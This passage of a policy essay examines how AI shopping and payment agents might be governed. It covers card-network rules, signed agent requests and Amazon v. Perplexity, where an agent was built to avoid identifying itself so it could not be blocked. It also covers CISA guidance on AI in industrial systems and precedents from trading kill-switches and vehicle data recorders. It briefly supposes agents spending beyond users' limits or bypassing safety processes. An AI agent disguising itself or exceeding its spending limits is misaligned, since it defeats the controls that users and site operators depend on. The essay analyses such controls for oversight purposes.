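| Compulsory | Defined payment instructions, identity verification, acknowledgement of responsibility, order confirmations kept for 120 days | General card rules; Verifiable Intent is an open specification that companies may adopt |

The compulsory items in Visa's column come from TinyFish's summary of the rules and apply to agent payments on Visa's network. But shops don't have to use the Trusted Agent Protocol. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* offers it to merchants who want to recognise approved agents.

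Visa's rules also make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". It isn't clear how this fits with the requirement for defined instructions. If a user sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, it seems that the user never authorised the payment but must still pay under the responsibility clause. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has instead committed to covering erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network. A network that pays for agents' mistakes has a strong reason to be strict about which agents it registers.

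Neither approach helps much with a purchase that is within the limits but useless. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* takes an example from Goodwin's lawyers, in which an agent books a flight on the right route and under budget, but with a connection that leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The 120-day order confirmation would show what the agent bought, but not what the passenger asked for or why the agent chose that flight.

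Older card rules also fit agents badly. They distinguish payments that a customer starts from payments that a merchant starts, such as a subscription renewal. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that Mastercard requires a merchant-started payment to carry a Trace ID, which links it to the original authorisation and proves that the customer authenticated then. An agent that buys shoes weeks after the user's request fits neither category, because it is neither the customer nor the merchant.

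Visa says new models are still needed for verifiable signatures of intent, agent attestation and liability when no human is present. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, has drafted "Intent Services", a shared layer where payment companies could register and update what a consumer has authorised. This would help with the monthly budget, because a shop could see what the agent had already spent elsewhere. It would also create a shared record of people's shopping plans, so it matters a good deal who can read it. Finovate's *EMVCo Releases Framework for Card-Based Agentic Payments* gives 30 September as the deadline for comments, and PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* stresses that nobody has to adopt the draft yet.

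### Recognising an agent from a signed request

Browsers normally identify themselves to a website with a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the software. Any program can put any name there, so an agent can pass for an ordinary browser, and a thief's bot can pass for a well-known agent.

Signed requests prevent this impersonation. The agent joins agreed parts of each request into one string and signs it. The website rebuilds the string from the request it received and checks the signature against it. In Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce Framework*, the content delivery network, a company that passes traffic to many websites, does this check, so the shop doesn't have to write new code.

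The signature proves which key signed the request, but not that the user allowed the purchase, and the field names can mislead. Visa says "Agent Intent" in its protocol indicates that a trusted agent means to look at or buy a product, so the field describes the agent's purpose, not the user's. A "Consumer Recognition" object can show whether the customer already has an account with the shop. But Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* notes that the agent signs the consumer and payment objects with the same private key as the request, so an agent that has misunderstood its user would still produce valid signatures on all of them.

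Signing also gives a site no information about agents that don't sign their requests. The site can't block all unsigned traffic without also blocking ordinary customers, whose browsers don't sign either.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

That problem is central to the main American case on shopping agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, which has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to shop on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that the agent was not welcome. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have identified the Assistant and let Amazon block it.

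Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had already held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform could revoke a company's access even though users had shared their passwords with it. In March 2026 the district court applied that ruling to an AI agent, which no court had done before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). It found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, and ordered it to stop.

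The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) reasoned that the law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the person here was the user, who used the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity, which Congress was unlikely to have intended.

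The court stopped at the question of who had accessed Amazon's computers and did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. *Power Ventures* still stands. The August decision would be much less useful for an agent that runs in its maker's data centre and opens Amazon's pages from there, because the maker's servers would be in direct contact with Amazon's.

The decision also leaves Amazon several ways to keep agents out. Smith limited it to the facts in the record, left open other claims against Perplexity, such as tort, and wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If Amazon enforced those terms, customers could lose their accounts for using software that Perplexity designed. The ruling doesn't stop Amazon from blocking the Assistant by technical means.

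Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban. The August ruling sent the underlying case back to the district court, so Amazon may still win on a fuller record.

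### Power stations, water works and factories

A bad agent may lose a shop some money, but at a water company it could poison people, so the official advice for utilities is stricter. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partners, including the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The guidance lists risks including models that drift over time and AI systems that bypass safety processes.

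The guidance has four principles. According to SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT*, operators first have to understand how AI systems work and fail, and then use AI only where clear benefits outweigh the particular risks. CyberScoop reports that the guidance recommends "push-based" designs with strong boundaries, human oversight, and AI as an adviser for operators that go ahead.

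A water company could apply this by sending copies of its plant's sensor readings to an agent on a separate network, with no connection back in. The agent can recommend a lower chlorine dose, but it has no write access, so it can't change a setting itself. An engineer reads the recommendation and enters the new dose, and a conventional controller rejects any figure outside a fixed safe range. If the agent fails, the controller and the engineer keep the plant running. This setup covers several of the five demands, and most of it works even if the agent is hostile, because the missing connection doesn't depend on the agent behaving well.

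Operators who want an agent to act directly have to rely on permissions instead. Later guidance on agents in general, summarised in Reed Smith's *Interagency AI Agent Guidance*, advises against letting an agent change its own privileges or decide when to consult a person. It also recommends testing agents in a separate environment before giving them access to live systems. GovConExec adds that the agencies want autonomy to increase in phases, with human oversight of high-impact actions.

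The human operator is also a weak point in this design. A commentator in *Ensuring AI is Working For You ... Securely* warns that operators will unconsciously fixate on the AI's alerts and miss what is happening elsewhere in the system. After 200 sensible chlorine recommendations, an operator is also likely to start approving them without much thought, which leaves the fixed range as the real protection. In the same article, Agnidipta Sarkar of the security company ColorTokens praises the industrial guidance but finds little in it on containing an AI system that an attacker has already taken over. The guidance does call for failsafes and anomaly detection, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. But those help only if someone notices the attack or the failsafe covers it.

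None of this guidance is binding by itself, but a utility can make it binding on a supplier by refusing to connect anything that doesn't comply. A utility also has far fewer agents to assess than a card network does.

### Safety condition or locked door?

A company that can refuse connections from agents can use that power to shut out a competitor. In 2025, Amazon launched its own AI agents and sued to keep Perplexity's out. The guest post *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* describes the lawsuit as a familiar move by a monopolist that labels a popular kind of automation "unauthorized". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law.

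Registries of approved agents raise the same worry. If many shops rely on one card network's list, an agent that isn't on it could lose access to all of them at once, and a small developer may not know why. AP2's documentation warns of a related outcome, in which big retailers and payment companies build closed systems and a user's preferred agent works with only a few shops.

Operators reply that they have to tell customers' agents from attackers' bots, which can look alike. Visa reported that AI-driven traffic to American retail sites had grown by more than 4,700% in a year, and that bot detection can block legitimate agents by mistake. The fraud argument is good, but the traffic figure is weaker evidence about the load on sites, because growth that fast mostly shows how little traffic there was to begin with.

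Most shops also have a reason not to turn away too many agents. The Green Sheet points out that a shop that wrongly declines agents' purchases loses those sales, and that agents may learn to avoid it. This risk matters much more to a small shoe shop than to Amazon, whose customers will probably come back without the agent.

A condition is more credible when it matches the risk it is meant to address. A site worried about load can cap how many requests any agent makes per minute, and one worried about fraud can require a signed mandate. An outside developer can meet both conditions, and the operator's own agent should have to meet them too. A flat refusal is harder to justify. Amazon announced its refusal before Comet was released, so it can't have been responding to Comet's behavior, though it may have had other grounds. When Amazon later had to show harm, the Ninth Circuit found its evidence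 weak. Amazon's declarations suggested that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

Perplexity's conduct isn't easy to defend either, since a shop can't apply even a fair condition to an agent it can't detect. But Perplexity had good reason to expect that identifying the Assistant would get it blocked. The AI AGENT Act would address this by requiring large platforms to admit registered agents on fair terms. Without a guarantee like this, the makers of rival agents will be tempted to keep them looking like ordinary browsers, and sites will find it harder to tell them from the bots they are right to block.

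## Why such demands may or may not become binding

A card network can change its conditions in a few months, while a legal rule usually takes years but binds companies whether or not they agree to it. Regulators have already written such rules for trading algorithms and for cars, where an action is often over before anyone can examine it.

### Trading algorithms

By 2010, some American stockbrokers were letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier with no checks along the way, a practice known as "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, calculated that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, with an average order of 300 shares at $20 a share, could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in the two minutes it might take to notice the fault.

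The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The SEC had already proposed the rule in January 2010 when, on 6 May, share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. It cited that episode to help justify adopting the rule in November. Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011, though the SEC gave brokers until 30 November to set up the credit and capital limits.

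On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had almost exactly the kind of accident the rule was written to prevent. Knight had installed new software on its order router, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, where an obsolete function was still live. That function was supposed to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and never retested the function. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

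The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight had no procedure for halting its router when it malfunctioned. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which triggered the obsolete function on those too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Staff had received 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

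In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was the first enforcement action under the rule. It came 27 months after most of the rule took effect. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss probably deterred other brokers more than the penalty did.

The EU's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling everyone's. *Kill functionality* (2017), from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator,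 explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset, though firms don't need a single button.

The regulation comes close to all five demands. Firms set limits on the price, value and number of an algorithm's orders before they deploy it. After a set number of repeated executions, software has to disable the system until a designated employee turns it back on. This control might well have stopped Knight's router early. Alerts must appear within five seconds, and firms have to compare their own logs with those of exchanges and brokers. The regulation leaves much of the verification to the firms, which assess themselves every year and test their systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months.

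### Crash recorders and driverless cars

After a car crash, investigators often can't tell what the driver did beforehand. An event data recorder saves details such as speed and braking from the last few seconds before the crash. Carmakers had begun to install recorders voluntarily, and *Event Data Recorders* (2006), a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, standardised the data. The rule didn't require carmakers to install recorders, but any they did install had to save the same core data and keep it through a crash test. Carmakers also had to ensure that investigators could buy a tool to read the data.

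NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) reports that the regulator proposed making recorders compulsory in 2012 and withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly every new car already had one. In model year 2021, 99.5% of cars and other light vehicles had a recorder. Getting recorders into cars didn't require a mandate, but it isn't clear how much the common format helped, since an estimated 92% of model year 2010 vehicles already had some recording ability before the format rule fully applied.

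Improving the record has been much slower. NHTSA first proposed recording eight seconds of data before a crash, but settled for five after public comments. In December 2015, Congress ordered a study of whether that was enough. The researchers found that recorders had missed the start of evasive steering in 64% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of crash, and that 20 seconds would capture what drivers did in 90% of the cases they analysed. NHTSA adopted the 20-second requirement in December 2024, for vehicles built from September 2027.

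Carmakers then petitioned for more time. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases the requirement in from September 2028 to September 2031, so it will not fully apply until nearly sixteen years after Congress acted. The regulator estimates the delay will save the industry $36 million to $90 million. Safety campaigners objected that meeting the requirement takes only minor software work and a little more memory, while suppliers said it could mean larger backup power supplies and new crash tests.

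Regulators made data recorders compulsory for automated driving from the start. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, and the United Nations (2020) lists it as in force since 22 January 2021. According to the copy published by Lexploria, the system can switch on only if its data recorder is working. An equivalent rule for AI agents would stop them from making payments while their logs weren't working.

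The recorder is mainly meant to help regulators judge safety and to show when the system was in control, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs. The drafters accepted that the data could also help settle liability, but didn't make that the goal. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, adds a simple outside check by requiring the maker's documents to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps it.

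On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists data storage, audited safety management and continuous reporting on real-world performance among the requirements. The global technical regulation took about ten years to finalise, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). That delay did less damage than it might have because driverless cars spread much more slowly than predicted, but agents that buy things and move money are already in use.

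### Which agents resemble a broker's algorithm?

Regulators had three advantages in these cases. First, they dealt with parties who needed their permission, such as registered brokers and carmakers seeking approval for a driving system. Second, they had a chokepoint, since every order has to reach an exchange and every new car model has to meet the rules before it goes on sale. Third, software could measure relevant details of the action, such as an order's price or a car's speed. Some AI agents share these features, but others have none of them.

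| Agent | Licensed party | Chokepoint | Measurable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's payment agent | The bank | The payment system | Amount, payee and time |
| A consumer's shopping agent | The card issuer, but often not the agent's maker | The card payment | Price and shop, but not whether the user wanted the item |
| A manufacturer's invoice agent | None for the agent, though its bank is licensed | The company's bank account | Amount and supplier |
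| A recruitment agent | None | None that all employers share | Each rejection, but not easily its fairness |
| A coding agent on someone's own computer | None | None for work done locally | Commands, but harm depends on context |

The bank's agent is the obvious candidate for a binding rule, because a supervisor could adapt much of the trading regulation to it. Legislators can create a licensed party where there is none, as Warner's bill would by requiring agents' providers to register. It is harder to create an intermediary that can block an agent's actions before they take effect. If a coding agent deletes a folder on its owner's laptop, the deletion doesn't pass through a bank, exchange or card network that could have refused it.

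### Who wants binding rules?

An incident helps regulators justify a rule only if the rule addresses what went wrong. Knight's losses were a good argument for automatic limits and a way to halt the router. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is a better argument for prompt notice to victims than for spending caps, so a government that legislates in response may leave out most of the five demands.

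Disputes over money create steadier pressure. British banks must often reimburse customers whom criminals trick into sending a payment, but a customer's "gross negligence" can affect the claim. UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) says it isn't clear whether using an agent changes what counts as gross negligence. If a customer told an agent to pay any invoice that arrived by email, and it sent £3,000 to a fraudster, the bank might argue that the customer was grossly negligent, but it would need a record of the instruction. The more such claims banks have to pay, the more reason they have to insist on a record.

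Insurers could also impose such demands. As they exclude AI from ordinary policies, companies bear more of the losses their agents cause, and any insurer that offers cover can require companies to keep logs or practice stopping their agents. Those conditions would bind only policyholders, but they would also let legislators see which controls companies can afford.

Some of the demand comes from firms that the rules would bind. UK Finance, which represents about 300 banks and other financial firms, supports "know your agent" standards for verifying an agent's identity, intent and authorisation. It also says that banks may struggle to influence the big technology companies that supply agents, and that vendors may not hand over the documents banks need to show compliance, so it suggests that regulators set out what they expect of vendors. A bank that can't get logs through negotiation might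 welcome a rule requiring the vendor to provide them.

Common rules also protect careful firms from careless competitors. In 2009, a broker that checked every order was slower than one offering naked access, which skipped those checks. The SEC received 47 letters on its proposal to require checks. Nearly all commenters supported the general aim, although several asked for changes.

### The political outlook for 2027

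Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation is much more likely than before, but it would still need President Trump's signature. It also isn't clear that agents' records would be a priority. Candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which are easier to explain to voters than a delegation credential.

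Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The first three overlap with examinable execution, but a compact among governments wouldn't by itself oblige any company to keep a log. Burnham also wants international principles to come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the plan could delay binding rules in Britain even if it succeeds abroad.

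### The case against, and the replies

Existing law already makes firms responsible for what their agents do, which is why the FCA prefers to apply the rules it has. Nair (2026), in *Warner Drops the AI AGENT Act*, reports that the FTC took a similar position in a March policy statement. The trading precedent is a good argument against relying on legal responsibility alone. Before 2010, brokers were already legally responsible for every order under their identifier, which gave them a reason to install controls, yet the SEC found that some used no checks at all and others relied on their customers' assurances. The argument is weaker where a firm would quickly suffer the loss itself, as the furniture maker would if its agent paid a fake invoice.

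UK Finance thinks new rules, or even new guidance, would be premature. It fears that regulators would write guidance before they understood the technology and then have to revise that guidance. It would prefer workshops, informal advice and supervised testing. Its members already report slow approvals, including one that took 18 months. It also points out that there is no agreed definition of "agentic AI".

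The definition may matter less than it seems, because the market access rule applies whether a person or an algorithm placed the order, and a rule on payments could likewise apply to any payment that the account holder didn't approve individually. UK Finance calls liability one of the areas most in need of clarity, but talks can't make a technology company pay for a bank's loss. It also wants to revise the rules on authenticating payments, because they limit how many purchases an agent can make. Its case for waiting is much stronger for detailed technical rules than for rules on who pays.

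Detailed rules become outdated. NHTSA set the five-second window in 2006, and some new cars may still use it in 2031. The usual answer is to require a result and leave the method open, as ESMA did when it asked for a single decision rather than a single button. But open wording leaves firms to judge whether they comply. The market access rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and Knight's compliance staff concluded that theirs were. A sensible compromise is to put the result in law and the numbers in a standard that a regulator can update quickly.

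Records also threaten privacy. An anonymous commenter on the crash-recorder rule warned that misuse of data on speed, braking and seat belts could have serious implications for owners. A log of everything a personal assistant does would be far more revealing. Crash recorders limit the problem by holding data briefly and saving it permanently only after a crash or similar event. Agents could similarly keep full details of a payment and discard those of an idle search. This would work less well than it does for cars, because a crash is obvious at once, while a bad purchase may not be noticed for months. The EU trading regulation has another useful idea. When a broker's client passes its market access on to its own clients, the broker must be able to tell their orders apart but doesn't need to know who they are.

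The worry that compliance will become paperwork is harder to answer, because this happened at Knight. In its assessment, Knight mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate controls or merely note that they existed. In March 2012, five months before the router failed, the chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC held that this wasn't the same as certifying compliance.

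A better rule would require a test result instead of a signature. If Knight had been required to send its router a duplicate order in a test system and show that the order was blocked, it would have been much harder to sign a certificate in error. The equivalent tests for an agent are the $500.01 order and the unannounced stop drill. Even so, a firm can pass the required tests and still miss a fault they don't cover, and someone outside the firm has to read the results.

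Strict rules may also favour large firms, which can spread the cost of audits over more customers. Regulators can reduce this advantage by giving small firms longer to comply, as NHTSA did when it gave small carmakers until September 2032. But if registered agents are slow, expensive or constantly asking permission, people will run unregistered ones on their own machines, and extra time for firms won't prevent that. Carmakers raised a similar problem when they warned that the original deadline might lead them to disable crash recorders, since the rule applied only to cars that had them.

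The SEC avoided much of this by placing the check with the broker. Customers could use their own algorithms without showing them to anyone, but the broker had to check their orders against its limits. A bank could similarly refuse any payment an agent attempts outside the customer's signed mandate, whoever wrote the agent. This gives whoever runs the check a lot of power, which they may use to keep out competitors, and it doesn't prevent harm from actions that never go through such a check.

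### Signs to watch for

Several dates and decisions will show whether these demands become binding, but the older cases suggest that progress may be slow. If the FCA took as long after its November 2026 statement to bring its first case over agents as the SEC took under the market access rule, the case would come in February 2029.

| When | Movement towards binding rules | Movement away |
|---|---|---|
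| From January 2027 | A committee of the new Congress votes on the AI AGENT Act or a similar bill | Hearings, but no vote by the end of the year |
| From 1 May 2027 | Canada's supervisor uses Guideline E-23 to ask banks for agents' limits and logs | It examines only the models inside them |
| During 2027 | The G20 compact includes a deadline for telling victims about incidents | It contains only general language about human control |
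| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties on logs and stop buttons apply on schedule | The EU postpones them again |
| By February 2029 | A regulator penalises a firm or manager for missing agent records | Serious losses occur and no regulator acts |
| No date set | NIST publishes a practice guide on agent identity, and contracts or examiners begin to cite it | The project ends without a guide, or nobody uses it |
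| No date set | Visa or Mastercard requires a signed mandate for every agent payment | Networks absorb agents' mistakes without asking for better evidence |

A NIST guide would not be binding, just as the 2006 rule did not require carmakers to fit recorders, but a shared format makes it much easier for a regulator or card network to demand records later. A compulsory card-network rule would affect more purchases and would not require legislation. The first enforcement action would show how much evidence a regulator considers enough, which neither the guide nor the card-network rule can do. In Knight's case, the regulator expected much more than a list of controls and a chief executive's signature.
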